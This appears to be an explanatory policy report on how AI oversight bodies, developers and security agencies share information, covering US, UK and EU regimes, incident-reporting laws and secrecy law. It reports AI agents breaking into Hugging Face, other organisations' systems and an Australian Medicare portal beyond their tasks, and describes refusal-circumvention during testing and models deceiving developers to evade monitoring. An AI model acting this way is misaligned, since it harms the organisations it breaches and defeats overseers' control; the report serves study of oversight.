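# Information-sharing rules between an AI oversight body, developers and national security agencies

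## Who holds what, and why they must exchange it

An AI oversight body is a public institution that tests, monitors or regulates advanced artificial intelligence, with or without legal powers of compulsion. It focuses mostly on frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their time, and on developers, the companies that train them. To judge a model, the body needs things that the developer keeps secret. To know which dangers to test for, it also needs help from security agencies (intelligence services, defence ministries and national cyber-security centres), which have secrets of their own. Information-sharing rules determine what the body may receive from each side, how it must protect what it holds, and whom it may tell.

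Three AI oversight bodies matter most in late 2026. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the European Union has the AI Office. Of the three, only the AI Office can order a developer to hand anything over.

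### What each party knows

A developer holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which a thief with enough computing power could copy and run. It also knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found before release, and what has gone wrong since. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* recounts two cases from 2026. In one, OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached that company's production database. In the other, four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. The victim of such a break-in can see that someone got in, but the developer's servers hold the fullest record of the AI agents' instructions and each step they took.

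Security agencies know what hostile governments and criminal groups are planning. They also know which steps in making a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon defeat most people who try, and a tester needs that knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would get an attacker past those steps. Agencies may also learn of a theft or infiltration before the company does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major customer of Nvidia, the chip maker, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. Whether or not the officials are right, a company has few ways to reach such a conclusion about its own customers.

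The oversight body can compare unreleased models from competing developers, who cannot examine each other's. By May 2026, five developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. It had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI also tests foreign models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro among its evaluations for April 2026. With this access, CAISI can tell whether a weakness is limited to one company or common to the whole industry, and can see when one developer calls a model safe that another would hold back.

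### The three bodies

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again after the president renamed AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Congress has never given it a permanent statute. A House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would do so, but the bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the next Congress convenes in January 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026 and that the bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said even $20 million was insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. CAISI's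 $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

CAISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyber-security, biology and chemical weapons. It coordinates on methods and assessments with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence community. So it is a civilian office that depends on others for anything classified. It has been moving closer to the intelligence community and the White House. In October 2026 Trump named the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as his AI czar, and officials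 have asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

UK AISI is better funded but has no more power. A House of Commons committee concluded in 2026 that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation, and it listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers, with UK AISI supplying the technical evidence, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Voluntary access can be fragile, as events in September 2026 showed. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear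 that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and by 12 October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The institute works openly with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that defends British networks. The government has asked the two, together with the digital ministry, to work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Later in October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, make developers test their models, and punish refusal, according to Smith (2026), an opponent, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith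 worries that a country with no frontier developer of its own can't risk annoying foreign ones, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. That is a fair worry, but British testing was still voluntary when those UK releases were delayed or withheld, so the 7% is limited evidence of what compulsory testing would add.

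The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in 2024, and draws its powers from the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office is the weakest of the three on security. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Office therefore has no intelligence service to support it as GCHQ can support UK AISI, and it learns about threats largely from what national governments choose to tell it.

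### The vocabulary of secrecy

Confidential business information means trade secrets and other commercial information whose release would harm the company that supplied it. One example is a developer's recipe for mixing its training data, which could let a rival skip many failed experiments.

Classified information is restricted by law to people who have a government security clearance and need it for their work. An example is an intercepted message showing that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of a developer's engineers. American rules grade this information by the harm to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

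A person must meet two conditions to read classified information. The first is a clearance, which is a government's finding, after vetting, that it can trust the person with information up to a given grade. Only an evaluator with at least a secret clearance could read a secret report on that recruited engineer. The second is need to know, which means that the person's present work requires this particular information. A cleared evaluator assigned to biological risks would therefore not get the report.

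The other two rules apply after information has been shared. Under originator control, whoever supplied the information decides whether it may be shared further. If a British agency tells CAISI that a hacking group is misusing an American model, CAISI needs the agency's permission before it warns the developer. Purpose limitation allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was given. Under such a rule, a body that received an unreleased model to test its knowledge of pathogens could not pass the test transcripts to officials investigating the developer's advertising.

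Several of these rules can apply to the same report. Suppose CAISI tests whether an unreleased model can help design a nuclear weapon. The test questions come from the Department of Energy and are classified, the model's behaviour is the developer's confidential business information, and an allied government has supplied a tip about who might misuse the model. The finished report would be subject to all three restrictions. Few people at the developer could lawfully read it, even though only the developer can change the model.

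### Results that are dangerous whoever owns them

Secrecy law mostly depends on whose information something is. But some AI test results would be harmful to release no matter whose they were, because of how testers get them. To find out what a model can do at its worst, testers have to draw the ability out, which the field calls elicitation. They find wording that gets round the model's refusals, connect the model to the right software, and break a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. A good record of a dangerous-capability test is therefore also a set of instructions for misusing the model, and the model's answers may themselves be hazardous.

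Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, adds that results alone can also help an attacker. A leaked finding about a model's strengths can lead rivals or malicious groups to research they would not otherwise have thought promising, and an estimate of how much a model would help with a particular misuse could give someone a reason to steal the model. Sharing only "safety" work does not solve the problem, because research that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable, which helps whoever holds the system, whatever their purpose.

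The gap in the law is clearest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. If a university team found a reliable way to get weapons advice out of such a model, the developer would have no trade secret at stake. The finding would usually not be classified either, because American classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The long-standing exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who writes it down. The developer also could not fix the copies already in circulation. In such a case, the only protection may be the team's own judgement.

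How much of this applies to a given result depends on how much detail is shared. A statement that a model passed 30% of a set of hacking exercises gives an attacker very little, and it may help a hospital decide how fast to patch its computers. The prompts and tools used to get that figure could help an attacker more.

### The flows, and the harm on either side

Information moves along four routes, the first of which runs from the developer to the oversight body. If developers share too little, the body tests a finished product without knowing what the developer's own staff have seen go wrong. This matters because, as the Commons committee heard, companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. If developers share too much, one small office holds the secrets of several competitors and becomes a better target for spies than any of them. Thurnherr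 also points to a slower harm. A developer that sees a body mishandle its information may stop supplying anything the law does not require, and the body may not know enough to ask for what is missing.

The second route runs from security agencies to the oversight body and developers. If agencies withhold what they know, testers prepare for imagined attackers, and a developer may leave open a weakness that a known thief is exploiting. But a warning that reveals too much can expose the informant or intercept behind it, and the agency can lose that source. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers part of this exchange by protecting companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack with each other and with the government. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Act expires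 on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, and that the House has voted to extend it through 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill. The Act deals with cyber threats and defences, so a warning that terrorists hope to use a model for a biological attack would need another channel.

The third route runs from the oversight body to security agencies. If the body shares nothing, the people who defend hospitals and power grids may learn of a model's hacking ability only when criminals do. The harm from sharing too much is easier to miss. A software flaw that a model finds during a test is useful to a spy agency that breaks into computers as well as to one that protects them. Developers who submitted a model for a safety test may also find that they have been supplying intelligence, or evidence against themselves, and share less next time.

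The fourth route carries information to the public and to other governments. Without it, nobody can check the body's work or the developer's claims, and foreign testers must repeat work that others have already done. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's public reports on models had stopped. But too much openness spreads the dangerous methods described above and gives away commercial secrets. Thurnherr would keep test results on an unreleased model from the wider group of national institutes, except perhaps a few trusted allies, and would decide case by case once the model is on sale.

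Sharing on the last two routes affects sharing on the first. A developer deciding what to show CAISI or UK AISI has to guess where the material will go next. If the likely destination worries the developer, it can send less, as long as its cooperation is voluntary.

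## What developers give the oversight body

A developer can give the oversight body anything from a policy already on its website to the weights of its best model. The body can learn more from more sensitive material, but the developer also loses more if that material leaks.

### From published policies to weights

The least sensitive item is the developer's safety framework, a published policy that describes which dangers the company tests for, what results would worry it and what it would then do. The oversight body can hold the developer to its own commitments, but these are often vaguely worded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most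 of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. The scores measure what companies had committed to on paper in 2025, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

A test summary gives the body the results of the developer's own tests on one model, for instance that the model could complete most of a simulated break-in without help. But the developer chose the tests, and from a summary alone the body can't easily tell whether a model seems harmless because it is or because the tests were easy to pass.

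Incident reports cover events outside the tests. A model may do nothing alarming in a hacking exercise, then break into a server during a routine research task to get data it needs. The oversight body can learn from these reports which dangers the tests missed, but only if the developer noticed the incidents.

With access to an unreleased model, the oversight body no longer has to rely on the developer's account. It can ask the model questions that the developer has never seen, and ask a rival's model the same questions. Testing before release also gives the developer time to fix any problems the body finds.

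A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers can learn little about its abilities from a refusal. If a tester asks a model to plan the production of a nerve agent and it declines, the tester learns that the refusal holds against that wording, but not whether the plan would have worked. A version with its model safeguards removed will answer. The answer matters because attackers keep finding wording that gets round refusals, and a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. By comparing the two versions, the tester can also see how much of the protection comes from the model safeguards and how much from the model's lack of knowledge.

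Internal logs record what a developer's models did during training and in the company's own work: the instructions they received, the commands they ran and the results. They show how models behave in many situations that no tester thought to set up. The body could use them to find incidents that the developer overlooked or to check whether a report is accurate. The logs also contain much of the developer's unpublished research.

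The final item is the model's weights. An oversight body that held them could run the model on its own machines without the developer seeing its questions. It could test how easily retraining removes the model's safeguards, and study the model's internal computations for signs that it can detect when it is being tested. It could also check that the model it tested is the one on sale. But anyone who stole the body's copy would have the full model that the developer paid to train. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and giving testers remote access, but the body would then lose most of these extra findings.

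### Access by agreement

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

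The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. Testing after release is useful because developers change their products and users find new ways to draw out abilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that some of the 40-odd evaluations CAISI had completed were of unreleased models, and that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security experts from several agencies. A developer that signs with this civilian office should therefore expect other agencies to see some of the work.

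CAISI will also test the new signatories' models in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This lets testers use questions that they could not lawfully type into a company's website. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so someone generally has to install the model on them. Testing there could therefore put a copy of the weights on machines outside the developer's control, even if the developer only meant to offer a test.

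A developer that declines to take part breaks no law and pays no fine, and CAISI cannot delay its release. (The 30-day access window in Executive Order 14409 is separate and concerns security agencies.) CAISI could still test the released product, as it does with Chinese models, but it would lose the chance to get problems fixed before release and would probably never see a version without model safeguards. A company that has signed can also cooperate half-heartedly, by sending a model only days before launch or withholding the more revealing version.

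Developers have reasons to agree to testing. The Commerce Department has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and a company that refused while five competitors took part would stand out. But a developer that expects a bad result has the most to gain from delay, so this pressure is weakest in the cases that matter most. The count of 40 evaluations shows that cooperation is routine, but it doesn't measure what companies have withheld.

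### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act makes information-sharing mandatory. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, to document how they trained and tested each model and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay.

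The general-purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad phrases into specific tasks. Stelling and colleagues note that developers can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and that signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office. Signatories must also give the Office a report on each model's risks and tests, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, since the Office will know less about them.

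If a developer hasn't supplied enough information, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A developer that sends an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine.

Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can do so if it cannot judge from the documents whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts, and it can require access to the model through a connection to the developer's servers or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding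 requests that month.

CAISI may see more of a model before launch than the AI Office does, because the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission also has to give a reason each time it uses these powers, whereas a company may let CAISI explore a model without a stated reason.

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed equivalent laws, but Congress has not. The three state laws share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1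 January 2027.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework (in Illinois, only from 2028) and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. In California the developer may choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to one. This reporting duty is the most unusual, since a company may use a model for its own research long before customers see it. But because the duty covers "any" assessment the developer has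 made, the developer decides how much to assess.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the definition is nearly word for word the same in the three texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian statute, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four kinds of event:

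- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

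"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. So only the last kind of event can count before anyone is hurt or a disaster has begun.

The reports are short. The developer gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, and can amend the report later. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services; in New York, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; and in Illinois, to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. None of these bodies specializes in testing AI. CAISI does not receive the reports automatically, although each state may pass them on to other authorities.

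The fine in California is up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois figures are the same, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a software reseller. These sums are small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. New York's fines apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

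From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no notes. The state gets a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private auditor will see more of the developer's secrets than the agency that relies on its findings.

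### Reporting deadlines

The Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms, while the states set one deadline for all critical safety incidents and a shorter one for emergencies.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
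| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
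| All three states, emergencies | Discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Learning of a serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Learning that the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber-security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
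| CAISI agreements | No reporting duty announced | None | None | None |

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government messages released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual model safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to make the server for Services Australia's statistics portal run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found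 no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after the security team recorded it. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email on the 11th, confirmed the flaw on the 15th and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on the 19th.

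OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post. On 16 September, six days after the email, the company published a policy for reporting its models' misbehaviour and six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests a reason: the policy puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice "as soon as possible".

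Of the three state laws in the table, only California's was in force, and it probably would not have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could only have counted as deception of the developer. On the published facts, the agent got past Services Australia's controls, not OpenAI's. If OpenAI found in its logs that the agent had also hidden its actions from the company's monitors, the case would be stronger, but someone would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. If the breach had counted, the 15 days for reporting it would have started by 12 August and ended by 27 August, two weeks before the email. Even then, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which had no duty to tell Australia.

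New York's and Illinois' laws had not taken effect. Their 72-hour deadline would have made the report due by 15 August, but both states use California's definition, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference.

The EU's Code seems to fit this incident better, because it covers serious cyber-security breaches even when nobody is injured. Its five-day reporting deadline would have ended on 17 August. But the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the Code would probably have applied only if the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe. It might not have applied even then, because OpenAI was using the agent internally and the victim was outside the EU. The CAISI agreements come with no announced duty to report incidents, and Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

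When an AI agent broke into a government's computers, none of these regimes clearly required its developer to tell anyone. They also contain no general duty to warn the organisation that a model has broken into, which needs the information most urgently. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw, but by then OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 34 days, and 29 of those had passed before it sent the email.

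Prosecutors can use other laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices that has no casualty threshold. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of failing to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if Bonta wins, he sued four months after the break-in, so any facts the lawsuit reveals will come late for people who could have acted on them.

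### How much to ask for

Legislators have repeatedly added and dropped requirements for what developers must disclose. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 left out both requirements, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. New York adopted the 72-hour deadline but dropped audits and whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois then adopted both the 72-hour deadline and audits.

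These choices reflect a disagreement about what an oversight body needs. One approach gives the body standing access to models and records and requires developers to report a wide range of events. The other has it ask narrow questions and explain each one, as the Commission must under Article 91.

The best argument for broad disclosure is that officials can't ask about something they don't know has happened. Australia's systems had not detected the intrusion, so no Australian official could have asked OpenAI about it. Public documents would not have prompted the question either, if Stelling and colleagues are right that such vague frameworks give outsiders little basis for judging what companies do.

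One argument for narrow requests is that CAISI, on $10 million a year, could not make sense of billions of runs and would mostly be storing secrets it had no time to read. Another is that companies behave differently when they expect an outsider to read everything. Engineers may stop writing frank memos if they fear a regulator will see them. A request with a stated purpose limits both problems, and a developer can more easily challenge it if the oversight body goes too far.

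A broad duty to report can also backfire if developers have no duty to look for incidents. In most of these regimes, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that never reviews its logs never faces a deadline. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. A law that punished late reports of incidents but did not require developers to check for them would have been harder on OpenAI than on a competitor that did not review its old runs.

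OpenAI has itself proposed a partial remedy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That closely describes the Medicare case. The idea is sound, even though a company that already does such monitoring gives up little by proposing it. However, the quoted proposal doesn't include any duty to tell the third party.

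The two approaches are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because a law can require developers to report many kinds of events but include very little about each one. The state laws already require only a few lines in the first report and allow corrections later. If they also covered break-ins that hurt nobody, and required developers to send the same few lines to the victim, the oversight body would learn of these incidents and could then request only the relevant logs. OpenAI would have had to send Services Australia a short message in August, and could have sent the findings of its full investigation when they were ready.

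## How developers' information is protected once it is handed over

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a test report on an unreleased model. The report includes how often the model completed simulated break-ins, some of the prompts that worked, an explanation of a training method that improved the model's hacking, and a description of a flaw the model found in widely used software. A rival would want the training method, and a criminal would want the prompts and the flaw. Several laws protect the report from some of these people at some stages. Otherwise, the developer depends on what CAISI promises in its agreement and how well it secures its computers.

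### Marking and public requests

The developer first marks the pages it considers secret. CAISI then adds its own label, "controlled unclassified information", which US agencies use for sensitive but unclassified material. The Freedom of Information Act, not either label, determines whether an outsider can obtain the report. Under the Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must supply them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person.

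Business information given to the government counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Supreme Court left open whether information without that assurance would also qualify. Gorsuch's majority opinion in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It rejected the test many courts had used for decades, which protected information only if its release would probably do substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. A trial court ordered release because the harm to grocers would not be substantial. The Supreme Court's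 vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, and the dissenters would have required proof of some harm.

A careful developer would therefore get CAISI's promise in writing before sending the test report, and would keep the same figures out of its own publications. Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, punishable by dismissal and up to a year in prison. A company can't sue under that Act directly, but it can ask a court to block a disclosure that would violate it. Agencies must normally warn the company before disclosing its information, to give it time to object.

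Protection also depends on who produced the information. If CAISI's staff had run the tests and written the report, the developer's training method would still be information obtained from a person, but CAISI's own scores might not be. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, could cover those scores. The CRADA statute lets an agency withhold certain results for up to five years, even if it produced them itself. In *DeLorme Pub. Co. v. NOAA* (vLex), a federal judge applied this rule to digital nautical charts that a government agency had made. It isn't clear that CAISI's testing agreements with developers are CRADAs. Edwards (2026) calls them simply "agreements" in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

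Congress could also pass a law ordering CAISI to publish test reports. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main Supreme Court case on what the government would then owe. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government must pay for them if it discloses or uses data after explicitly guaranteeing confidentiality. A statute had given that guarantee for data submitted between 1972 and 1978. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after 1978, because applicants then knew from the statute how the agency might use and disclose their data. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because the Trade Secrets Act alone did not guarantee companies confidentiality.

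A developer relying on CAISI's agreement would have a contractual promise, whereas Monsanto had a statutory one, so a court might treat the developer's claim differently. Even if the developer won, it would receive money, which would not make the information secret again.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. This duty covers outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission. The EU treaties also bind officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave office. The public can request Commission documents, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

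The UK has no equivalent of Article 78 for UK AISI, which is part of a government department and subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 41 of that Act exempts information the department received from someone else if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial harm, but officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 would not cover UK AISI's own findings in a test report it wrote, so it would have to rely on section 43 or the national security exemption to withhold them.

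### Access and storage

Any official with a lawful government purpose may read controlled unclassified information. This rule is looser than the need-to-know rule for classified material, and it doesn't require a clearance. An agreement can limit access to a list of named readers. CAISI could also divide the test report so that a specialist checking the software flaw never sees the training method.

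The secrecy laws above, including the penalties for officials who leak, don't stop outsiders from stealing information. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, its personnel agency. Article 78 requires European authorities to have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, but it doesn't say what that means for a file that a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal. A developer has to judge the oversight body's security for itself, though it may have less information about the body's computers than the body has about its model.

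### Can a voluntary report be used against its author?

CAISI can't punish a developer, but it may share a test report with agencies that can. The Trade Secrets Act offers little protection against this, because agencies usually have legal authority to share information for official purposes. A developer that wants to keep the report out of an enforcement case needs a rule limiting how the government may use it.

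The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of a cyberattack, also requires agencies to withhold from the public the information companies share under it. That information keeps any trade secret protection it had. Agencies may use it only for listed purposes, such as defending computers, preventing a specific threat of death and prosecuting espionage. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, except to inform new rules on cybersecurity.

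The Act was still in force when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) appeared on 23 November, but it is due to expire in December. It had lapsed during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that Congress backdated the February 2026 renewal to the original expiry date. This covered companies that had shared information in the meantime, though they could not have counted on it. Information shared before an expiry keeps its protection. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*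 (2026).

Even while it lasts, the Act would protect only part of the test report. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which include security flaws and methods of attack. The software flaw would qualify and some of the prompts might, but the training method would not. A company that shares information electronically must generally use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected from lawsuits, so a developer that emailed the flaw only to CAISI might not be protected.

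The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, also run by Homeland Security, covers a wider range of material on the security of systems such as power grids and hospitals. A company has to submit the information voluntarily and ask for protection. If it does so in good faith, neither the government nor anyone else may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Prosecutors may still use it in criminal cases, and any authority may use the same facts if it gets them elsewhere.

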